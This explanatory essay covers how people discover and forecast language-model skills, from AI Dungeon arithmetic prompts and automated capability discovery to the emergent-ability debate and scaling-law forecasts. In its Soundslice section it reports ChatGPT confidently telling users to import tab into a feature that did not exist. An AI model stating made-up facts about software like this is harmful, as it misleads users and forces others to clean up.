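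*you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, which the directory credits to Robertson, describes using the game to have GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to do it in two steps. It got the first step wrong, then recovered after more prompting. Robertson then used two separate sessions, one to return the first item in the list and the other to keep a running total. The model could do simple addition but struggled with larger sums, and twice Robertson had to ask again because the reply wasn't an answer. Robertson thought any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce this, but admitted nearly giving up several times.

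A commenter who tried it got much worse results. They pasted in the opening question and got a muddled reply suggesting a function called `recursive_sum()`. Robertson answered that they had probably stopped too early. But the reply may have come from the older GPT-2 rather than GPT-3. Some players later concluded that AI Dungeon used GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt and switched to GPT-3 only after that, and the commenter was quoting the first reply to a custom prompt.

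Nye and colleagues followed with a paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate steps in 2021. In 2022, Wei and colleagues published a paper on "chain-of-thought prompting," and Kojima and colleagues published one on getting the same effect without examples. *The Atlantic* covered the players' role in a 2026 article called *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. The title gives them too much credit, because Ling and colleagues had already published a paper on solving algebra problems with written explanations in 2017. The players found that a general model could already do something similar if they set up the right scene.

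GPT-3 may have learned to work step by step without being taught, but developers now train models to do it directly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes these "large reasoning models" as specially trained relatives of ordinary language models, still new in 2024. In May 2026, one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

Once people know about a skill, users may post examples of it online, where later crawls collect them, and developers may add training data for it. The first model to show a skill is therefore often the best one for studying whether the skill was learned without being taught.

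### Screenshots in Soundslice's error logs

Sometimes the first sign of a skill appears in a different company's software. The music website Soundslice has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation users can play and edit. Its co-developer Adrian Holovaty checks the error logs to see which images the scanner handles badly. In 2025 he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tab in ASCII characters, which the scanner wasn't designed to read.

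Holovaty (2025) writes in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the uploads puzzled him for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tab there to hear it played. Soundslice had never had such a feature. He and his colleagues considered putting up disclaimers, then decided to build a tab importer because new users kept expecting one. He was glad to help people but didn't like having to develop a feature because of misinformation. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* also covered the episode.

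The logs are good evidence that ChatGPT wrote tab for many people in ordinary use. They also show that the output looked enough like tab for people to want to hear it, but not whether the notes were right. Users who could read tab fluently would have had less need to hear it played, so those who uploaded it may have been among the least able to spot mistakes. Holovaty doesn't say how many uploads there were or name the model, and the logs can't show whether OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT on tab.

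The false claim probably came from patterns in web text, as the tab did. Web pages about tab often recommend software that can play it, and Soundslice is a site that plays written music, so advice to import the tab there is a plausible continuation. Next-token training makes a model likely to produce plausible text whether or not it is true, so a model could format the tab well and still be wrong about what to do with it.

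The episode is also a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it or other software can do. A chatbot's statement that it can write accurate tab may only repeat what people usually say about chatbots. Someone has to ask it for the tab and check the frets to find out whether it can.

ChatGPT's advice became correct when Soundslice built the importer. A later model that gives the same advice may have learned it from Soundslice's pages or from articles about the mistake.

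### One model testing another

Users find skills haphazardly, mostly by trying what interests them. Lu and colleagues automated the search with a method called Automated Capability Discovery. One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and checks the results. The same model can fill both roles.

The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it sees a random sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short computer program. The program contains several versions of the task, the instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. If a task has only one right answer, code can check the subject's answer. Otherwise another language model judges it.

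The scientist then checks its proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. To avoid repetition, the method finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist judges whether the new one is "interestingly new" by comparison. If it is, the subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

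A family of guitar tasks might ask for two-bar picking patterns that move between different pairs of chords, such as C to A minor. The scoring program could check that all six lines of the tablature are the same length, convert each fret number to a note and confirm that the note belongs to the chord written above it.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. Each task cost about 10 cents to create. People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks they saw to be clear and valid. They also checked whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the automatic scores agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two rates:

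F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of answers the automatic scorer marked correct that people also accepted, and R is the share of answers people accepted that the scorer also marked correct. The scorer marked slightly too many answers correct, and its agreement with people was lowest on the tasks they rated very difficult. This seriously limits its use for finding surprising skills, which are likely to involve difficult tasks.

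An example that Lu and colleagues highlighted shows how hard the scoring is. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three flat views, and they present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But the task contradicts itself, because the front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square topped by a 3-unit triangle) and the side view is only 5. GPT-4o also described a pyramid resting on the ground, although both views show something underneath the pointed top.

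The other example is supposed to show GPT-4o failing to follow simple instructions. The model had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place. A person would probably have changed it, but a computer following the steps literally might not, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog". Neither example is strong evidence of the skill or weakness it is meant to show.

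The search also covers only the tasks that the scientist proposes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, including one on musical composition with advanced theory. Because the abilities found in GPT-4o depended on which model was the scientist, Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about 20% of its proposals still counted as new, so the search was far from complete. But a new task isn't necessarily a new skill, since many puzzles may require the same abilities. The researchers suggest using their method to supplement existing tests.

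### Studying what people ask for

A company that runs a chatbot can also look for skills in its users' conversations. Reading them directly would invade privacy, and there are too many to read. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them all. It can show what people most often use Claude for and how this differs between languages.

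*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from such summaries, explains the main steps. A language model first writes a brief description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. It drops groups with too few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains details such as names.

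This could reveal a use that nobody at the company expected, since no one has to list skills beforehand. But the privacy rules also hide rare uses. If one conversation in 100,000 is about guitar tab, a sample of a million conversations would contain about ten, too few to form their own group under a minimum of 50. A sample of ten million would contain about 100, but the system might still put them in a larger group about music, and the summary might not mention tab.

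A lower minimum group size would show more rare uses but make it easier to identify someone from a summary. *CLIOPATRA* treats the removal of small groups as one of several protections, so a company can't simply switch it off to search for unusual skills.

Another, more basic limitation is that conversations show what people ask for, which may differ from what the model does well. Thousands of requests for tab would show that people want it, but the company would still need to check whether the notes were right. If everyone assumed the model couldn't write tab, nobody would ask for it, and the system wouldn't find the skill.

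### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden skills

When a tester suspects that a model has a skill but can't find a prompt that brings it out, a small amount of further training may help. The tester tries to give the model enough examples to learn what is wanted, but too few to teach the skill itself.

Suppose a chat model writes poor guitar tab. A tester could train it on 50 short tabs that use only C, A minor, F and G, then ask for patterns on D and E minor. If the model now gets the frets right, it must have already stored those chord shapes or worked them out from other things it knew, since the examples didn't include them. If it gets only the four practised chords right, the training probably taught it those.

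The test would be more convincing if the tester also gave the same 50 tabs to a similar model whose pretraining corpus had no guitar music. If that model improved just as much, the examples would be enough to explain the result.

Codex shows that the test stops working when there is too much training. Chen and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, so its 28.8% on HumanEval does not show that GPT-3 already had that level of skill. Starting from a GPT model helped the model learn faster but gave no better final result than starting from scratch. Codex learned most of what it could do from the code on GitHub.

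Sampling a model many times often takes less compute than training it further, so testers can try that first, as Liu and Tang did with their small model for ABC tunes. A negative result from either method is stronger evidence that a skill is absent than one failed prompt, but it still depends on the examples and settings the tester chose. Both methods also require someone to suspect the skill first.

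Researchers occasionally find an ability by looking inside a model. Murati recounts how Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked sentiment (whether a review was positive or negative), although nobody had trained the network to do so. This makes sense as a by-product of prediction, since angry and happy reviews continue with different words. But people recognised the unit because sentiment was a familiar idea, and a less familiar skill would be harder to notice in a list of numbers.

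### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Overlooking a model's skill with guitar tablature does little harm. Failing to bring out a skill that could help someone break into computers matters much more, because the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit security flaws. It credited the model's strong skill at this to general improvement in the model. The explanation for guitar tab instead traces the skill to particular pages that people happened to put online.

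The explanation is plausible because attacking software and repairing it both start with finding mistakes in the code. For example, a program might set aside room for a 64-character name but never check how long the name is. A programmer who notices this can add the missing check, while an attacker can type in a longer name and see what part of memory the extra characters overwrite. Training that makes a model better at finding such mistakes will help with both, even if nobody rewards it for attacks.

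Public reports of security flaws are also common on the web, so incidental exposure to them may have contributed. Outsiders can't measure how much, because they have neither the training data nor a version of the model trained without those reports. They also can't verify Anthropic's statement that it didn't target the skill.

Even if the statement is accurate, exploiting software flaws is a borderline case of an untaught skill, because developers deliberately train models to write and repair code, which requires much of the same knowledge. It resembles the earlier case of a chat model whose post-training included other kinds of music but no guitar tab.

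## Why does the training objective not say which skills will appear?

People have to look for skills in finished models because what developers can forecast well before training is the loss, and the loss is an average over everything in the corpus. It usually falls along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow. Wei and colleagues cite curves that held while the scale of training increased more than ten-million-fold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give a common form of the curve for a fixed amount of data:

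L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became. Developers fit L∞, N₀ and α to the losses of small models, then use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger one, but the curve has no term for guitar tab or any other skill.

### One kind of page in the average

The loss on a corpus is a weighted sum of the losses on each kind of text in it:

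L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Each w is one kind's share of the tokens, and each L on the right is the model's average loss on that kind.

Suppose that guitar tab makes up one token in 100,000 and that a model's loss on tab falls by 1.0, from 1.2 to 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) This is a large improvement, since the typical probability of the right token rises from about 0.30 to 0.82. But the loss on the whole corpus falls by only

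0.00001 × 1.0 = 0.00001

An error of 0.01 in a developer's forecast of the overall loss would be a thousand times larger than the change in that loss from learning guitar tablature.

A small share of a corpus can still be a lot of text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, one in 100,000 is 100 million tokens, or about 2.7 million bars with the simplified tokenizer used earlier. That may be plenty for learning the notation, although the experiments on invented biographies suggest that learning also depends on how much of the model's capacity other text takes up.

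Models with different skills can also have the same loss. If a second model learned no guitar tablature but improved just as much on an equal amount of knitting patterns, its average loss would be the same.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that any one task is a tiny slice of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

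In a small experiment, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that general language models made better recommendations as they grew, although researchers normally build specialised systems for that job. They thought that predictable loss encouraged companies to invest in large models, while unpredictable skills made it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing them.

### How scoring can produce a jump

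A skill may improve gradually and still seem to appear suddenly, depending on how people score it. Suppose a bar of tab has 16 characters on each of its six lines, 96 in all, and a test counts the bar as correct only if every character is right. If each character has the same chance p of being right and errors are independent, the share of perfect bars is p⁹⁶:

| Characters right | Average errors per bar | Perfect bars |
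|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.6 | 0.004% |
| 95% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 38% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 91% |

The number of errors falls steadily, but the share of perfect bars stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 test bars, a model that gets 95% of characters right has about a 48% chance of producing no perfect bars, in which case it would look no better than a model that can't write tab.

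Errors in real tab are not independent. Hyphens are easier to predict than frets, and one missing hyphen can misalign the rest of a line. If errors are concentrated in a few bars, more bars will be perfect than the formula predicts. A longer answer is still less likely to be perfect, because it has more places to go wrong.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models scored about as well as random guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from a phonetic alphabet. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

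In their cases, the size at which a skill appeared varied between models. On the same arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

They also describe a wrong guess about what a model was missing. When GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, Brown and colleagues suspected its design or training objective. They suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at the task without that change, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters. (As the previous section described, a better prompt may have been enough for GPT-3.)

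Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Their mathematical model starts with a loss per token that falls smoothly with size. The probability of one correct token is then e^(−loss), and the probability of n correct tokens is roughly

accuracy ≈ (e^(−loss))ⁿ

The table above uses this calculation, and they acknowledge that it wrongly assumes errors are independent. Doing the calculation in reverse makes GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition look less dramatic. If each answer has three digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit.

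Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement looked smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact answers. LaMDA's scores had seemed to jump on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks using the probabilities LaMDA gave to the options.

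More than 92% of the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option. This is strong evidence that scoring contributes to many jumps, but it doesn't show that 92% of them would disappear under a different scoring method.

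The evidence for smooth improvement in GPT-3 is also limited. Outsiders could test only four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they couldn't rule out a sudden change in that range.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave rising probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they also noted that many jumps occurred on tasks with short answers, where errors accumulating over a long answer can't explain them. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the reply fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

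The harsher score may be more relevant to users, because a guitarist needs the whole riff to be right and a program with one wrong character may not run. A smoother score can show progress earlier, but only if someone has thought to test the skill.

### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

Some jumps persist even when researchers measure probabilities. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly on 12 sets of questions during training. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

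Scores improved from the start on eight of the sets. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the threshold also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

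The Brier score shows why a smooth curve can be misleading. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

where lower is better. Above the threshold, the models' Brier scores were improving, but they had not yet beaten 0.75. The models were only becoming less confident in wrong answers, which takes no knowledge of the right ones.

A threshold in overall loss can't be used to predict whether a model will learn guitar tablature. Suppose two developers train on the same corpus, except that one filters out every tab. Their models could have almost identical losses and reach a loss of 2.2 at the same time, yet only one would have had tabs to learn from. Du and colleagues stress that overall loss is not the loss on a particular task, and that losses from different corpora aren't directly comparable.

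### Chance differences between training runs

Two models with the same design, data and size can also end up with different skills, because every training run starts with random weights and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually as models became wider or deeper.

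Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 34% chance (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9) that the two smaller models will fail to learn the skill and the two larger ones will succeed. The skill would then seem to appear suddenly between the second and third sizes, although the chance of learning it rose with every increase in size.

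Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact scoring had caused the split by measuring the highest loss on any token of the answer. The models still fell into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a gradual change can produce a sharp jump, but here the gradual change is in the chance of learning the skill, and a smoother score doesn't remove the jump.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, only some learned the format. With more than 20%, all of them did at least about as well as guessing. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with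 10%.

The distribution of training loss across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, with no such split, so an accurate forecast of the loss would not have shown which versions would learn to answer the questions.

Resetting part of a finished model takes less compute than training many models from scratch, but only approximates it. The open Pythia models allow a closer test because they include several full training runs at each size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when the model learned which earlier tokens to use for a task. These models are tiny by current standards, and chance may matter less in large ones, but a developer who trains a very large model only once can't measure how much it matters.

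### What a forecaster would still need to know

Outsiders don't know the share of each kind of text in a commercial model's corpus, and even the developer may not know it for unusual kinds such as guitar tab. The developer can also make an old forecast of the model's skills useless by later changing the corpus, for example by adding a collection of selected chess games.

A forecast must also specify the prompt. PaLM's translation scores, for example, depended so much on how the prompt named the language that an accurate forecast for one prompt could have been badly wrong for another.

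Post-training makes the result even harder to predict, because it can bring out a skill or, as with chess in GPT-4o, make it harder to elicit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training creates large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing. It therefore estimates the upper range of performance for a given amount of computing instead of a single expected score. It also warns that training on test-like tasks can make progress appear more predictable than it is.

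These problems apply even when researchers know which skill they want to predict. If nobody has defined the skill, there is no score to forecast yet.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Researchers have nevertheless forecast some scores accurately. Forecasting is easiest when small models already do better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI predicted such scores for GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of the computing.

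Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to make forecasts without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then used a statistical method to find the combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. One combination, which they interpret as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, for reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

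They use these combinations, S, to connect the computing spent on training, C, with the error rate E on another task:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α

θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models turns computing into general skills, so they differ between families. Because β and α describe the task and are the same for all families, researchers can combine dozens of models in one curve, where a single family might give them only three to five points.

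Ruan and colleagues report that several abilities thought to appear abruptly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. They published their fitted curves and promised to check them against future models, to guard against choosing a flattering curve afterwards.

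Their success is good evidence that many common skills improve together. But the 97% refers to variation in the tests they chose, so we can infer little from it about a skill that depends on a rare kind of page. Chess is an example of how far one skill may depart from the general pattern. In Google's 2026 tournament, Gemini 3 Flash Preview was rated 1,061 points above Claude Opus 4.5, a gap that differences in general ability seem unlikely to explain.

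### Fine-tuning as an early signal

A skill is harder to predict when every available model still scores at chance, because there is no upward trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can create such a trend. Models too weak to do a task from a prompt often begin to improve at it after training on examples, and with more examples, even weaker models improve.

They describe a model's score with a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold T:

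score = A · max(T − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the skill appears, and A is how quickly the score rises afterwards. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

T(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

The researchers fine-tuned many saved copies of a model on different numbers of examples and fitted both equations together. They then reduced D in the fitted equation to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

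They tested this on four benchmarks: MMLU, a broad set of exam questions; GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems; and tests of grammar (CoLA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They fitted the equations to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the later copies, they measured how early the method would have worked:

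| Benchmark | Computing needed for the skill, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Four successes out of four is encouraging, but the researchers chose tasks that larger models were already known to manage. An error of 0.1 may also matter more than it seems. For APPS, a difficult programming test, they estimated that Llama 2 would need a loss about 0.15 lower than that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same data.

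Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill that is already present, or it may speed up learning that more pretraining would have produced anyway. To apply the method to guitar tab, a researcher would need a set of training tabs and a way to score new ones, and so would already have identified the skill.

### How often do the trends hold?

A less selective test gives a worse result. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, revisited 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

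The result also depended on which text researchers used to measure the loss. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one corpus seemed to improve sooner when researchers measured the loss on web text, but models trained on the other corpus seemed better when they measured it on code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects and found clear differences in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one project, but in the other they rose and fell as the loss improved. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another task, the trend seemed to be missing from one project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

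The 39% isn't the success rate of all forecasting methods. A better score or more models might reveal a trend in some of the other 28 tasks, and the next model may not follow a smooth curve drawn through existing results. Still, the count by Lourie and colleagues is probably a better guide to what happens when someone picks a new benchmark and extends a simple trend, because it includes every task in a broad set, while Ruan and Snell and their colleagues demonstrated their methods on smaller selections.

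Schaeffer's follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), also starts by observing that particular skills remain much harder to predict than loss. Scores were still not easy to forecast, even after the earlier work showed that some jumps come from how skills are scored.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several newer methods that try to measure weak skills more finely or predict something closer to the task than the overall loss. PassUntil measures success rates too small for an ordinary test, which lets researchers see a trend among weak models. In the table of tab scores, the weakest model would need about 25,000 attempts on average to write one perfect bar, so this approach works best when a program can check the answers.

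Another method predicts the loss on one set of text from the loss on another, and researchers have extended such predictions to about 20 times as much compute. For guitar tab, they could collect tabs, measure several small models' losses on them, and estimate a larger model's loss on the same tabs. The average over the whole corpus would then no longer hide the loss on tabs. But most of a tab is hyphens, so even with an accurate forecast of this loss, they would need a second step to estimate how many fret numbers the larger model would get right.

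Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs would produce induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence the way it went before, such as by copying an earlier bar of guitar tab. Part of a model normally learns to attend to the previous token before the model can do this. In 30 small models with identical settings, the time when this part formed was an almost perfect predictor of the order in which the models learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came about 15% of the training run before induction appeared.

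A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 for the early sign. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the early sign gave a false alarm in all ten models that couldn't learn the skill. A stricter rule that combined several signs avoided this. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills whose early signs researchers already know. Nobody seems to have identified such signs for guitar tab.

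### Forecasting a skill nobody has named

All these methods begin with a skill that someone has chosen:

| Method | Result | What the forecaster needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in loss | simple curve on 18 of 46 tasks | a test and the scores of several models |
| Observational scaling laws | GPT-4's agent scores, predicted from weaker models | a test and the scores of many models |
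| Fine-tuning | four thresholds, each within 0.1 of the true loss | a test and training examples |
| Predicting loss on other text | forecasts up to about 20 times the computing | a collection of that kind of text |
| Early signs inside the model | order of learning in 30 small models | a known sign of that skill |

None of them tries to predict a skill that nobody has thought of. For example, a researcher could forecast that a model will write 38% of tab bars perfectly only after considering whether a language model might write music.

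Chess falls between the two. In 2022 Wei and colleagues gave it as an example of a task on which even the largest models did no better than chance. Forecasters could therefore have tried to predict when models would get better at it, but to succeed they would probably have needed to know that OpenAI was selecting chess games for its training data.

Wei and colleagues also wrote that people probably don't know all the tasks that models can do from a few examples. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that even a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities after training. They cite AI Dungeon, whose players could steer GPT-3 away from fantasy to almost any subject.

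A developer could reduce the problem by sorting the corpus into kinds of text and predicting the model's loss on each. If the categories were fine enough to separate guitar tab, a large predicted improvement on it would be a reason to test the model on tab before release. The developer would get a list of likely skills without having to think of them all beforehand.

Many skills, however, combine several kinds of text. With 1,000 kinds there are 499,500 possible pairs, most of which would not produce anything useful. Even if a list of the kinds of text in GPT-3's corpus had included fantasy stories and worked sums, no one could have predicted from it that the model would do arithmetic better when a wise wolf explained the steps.
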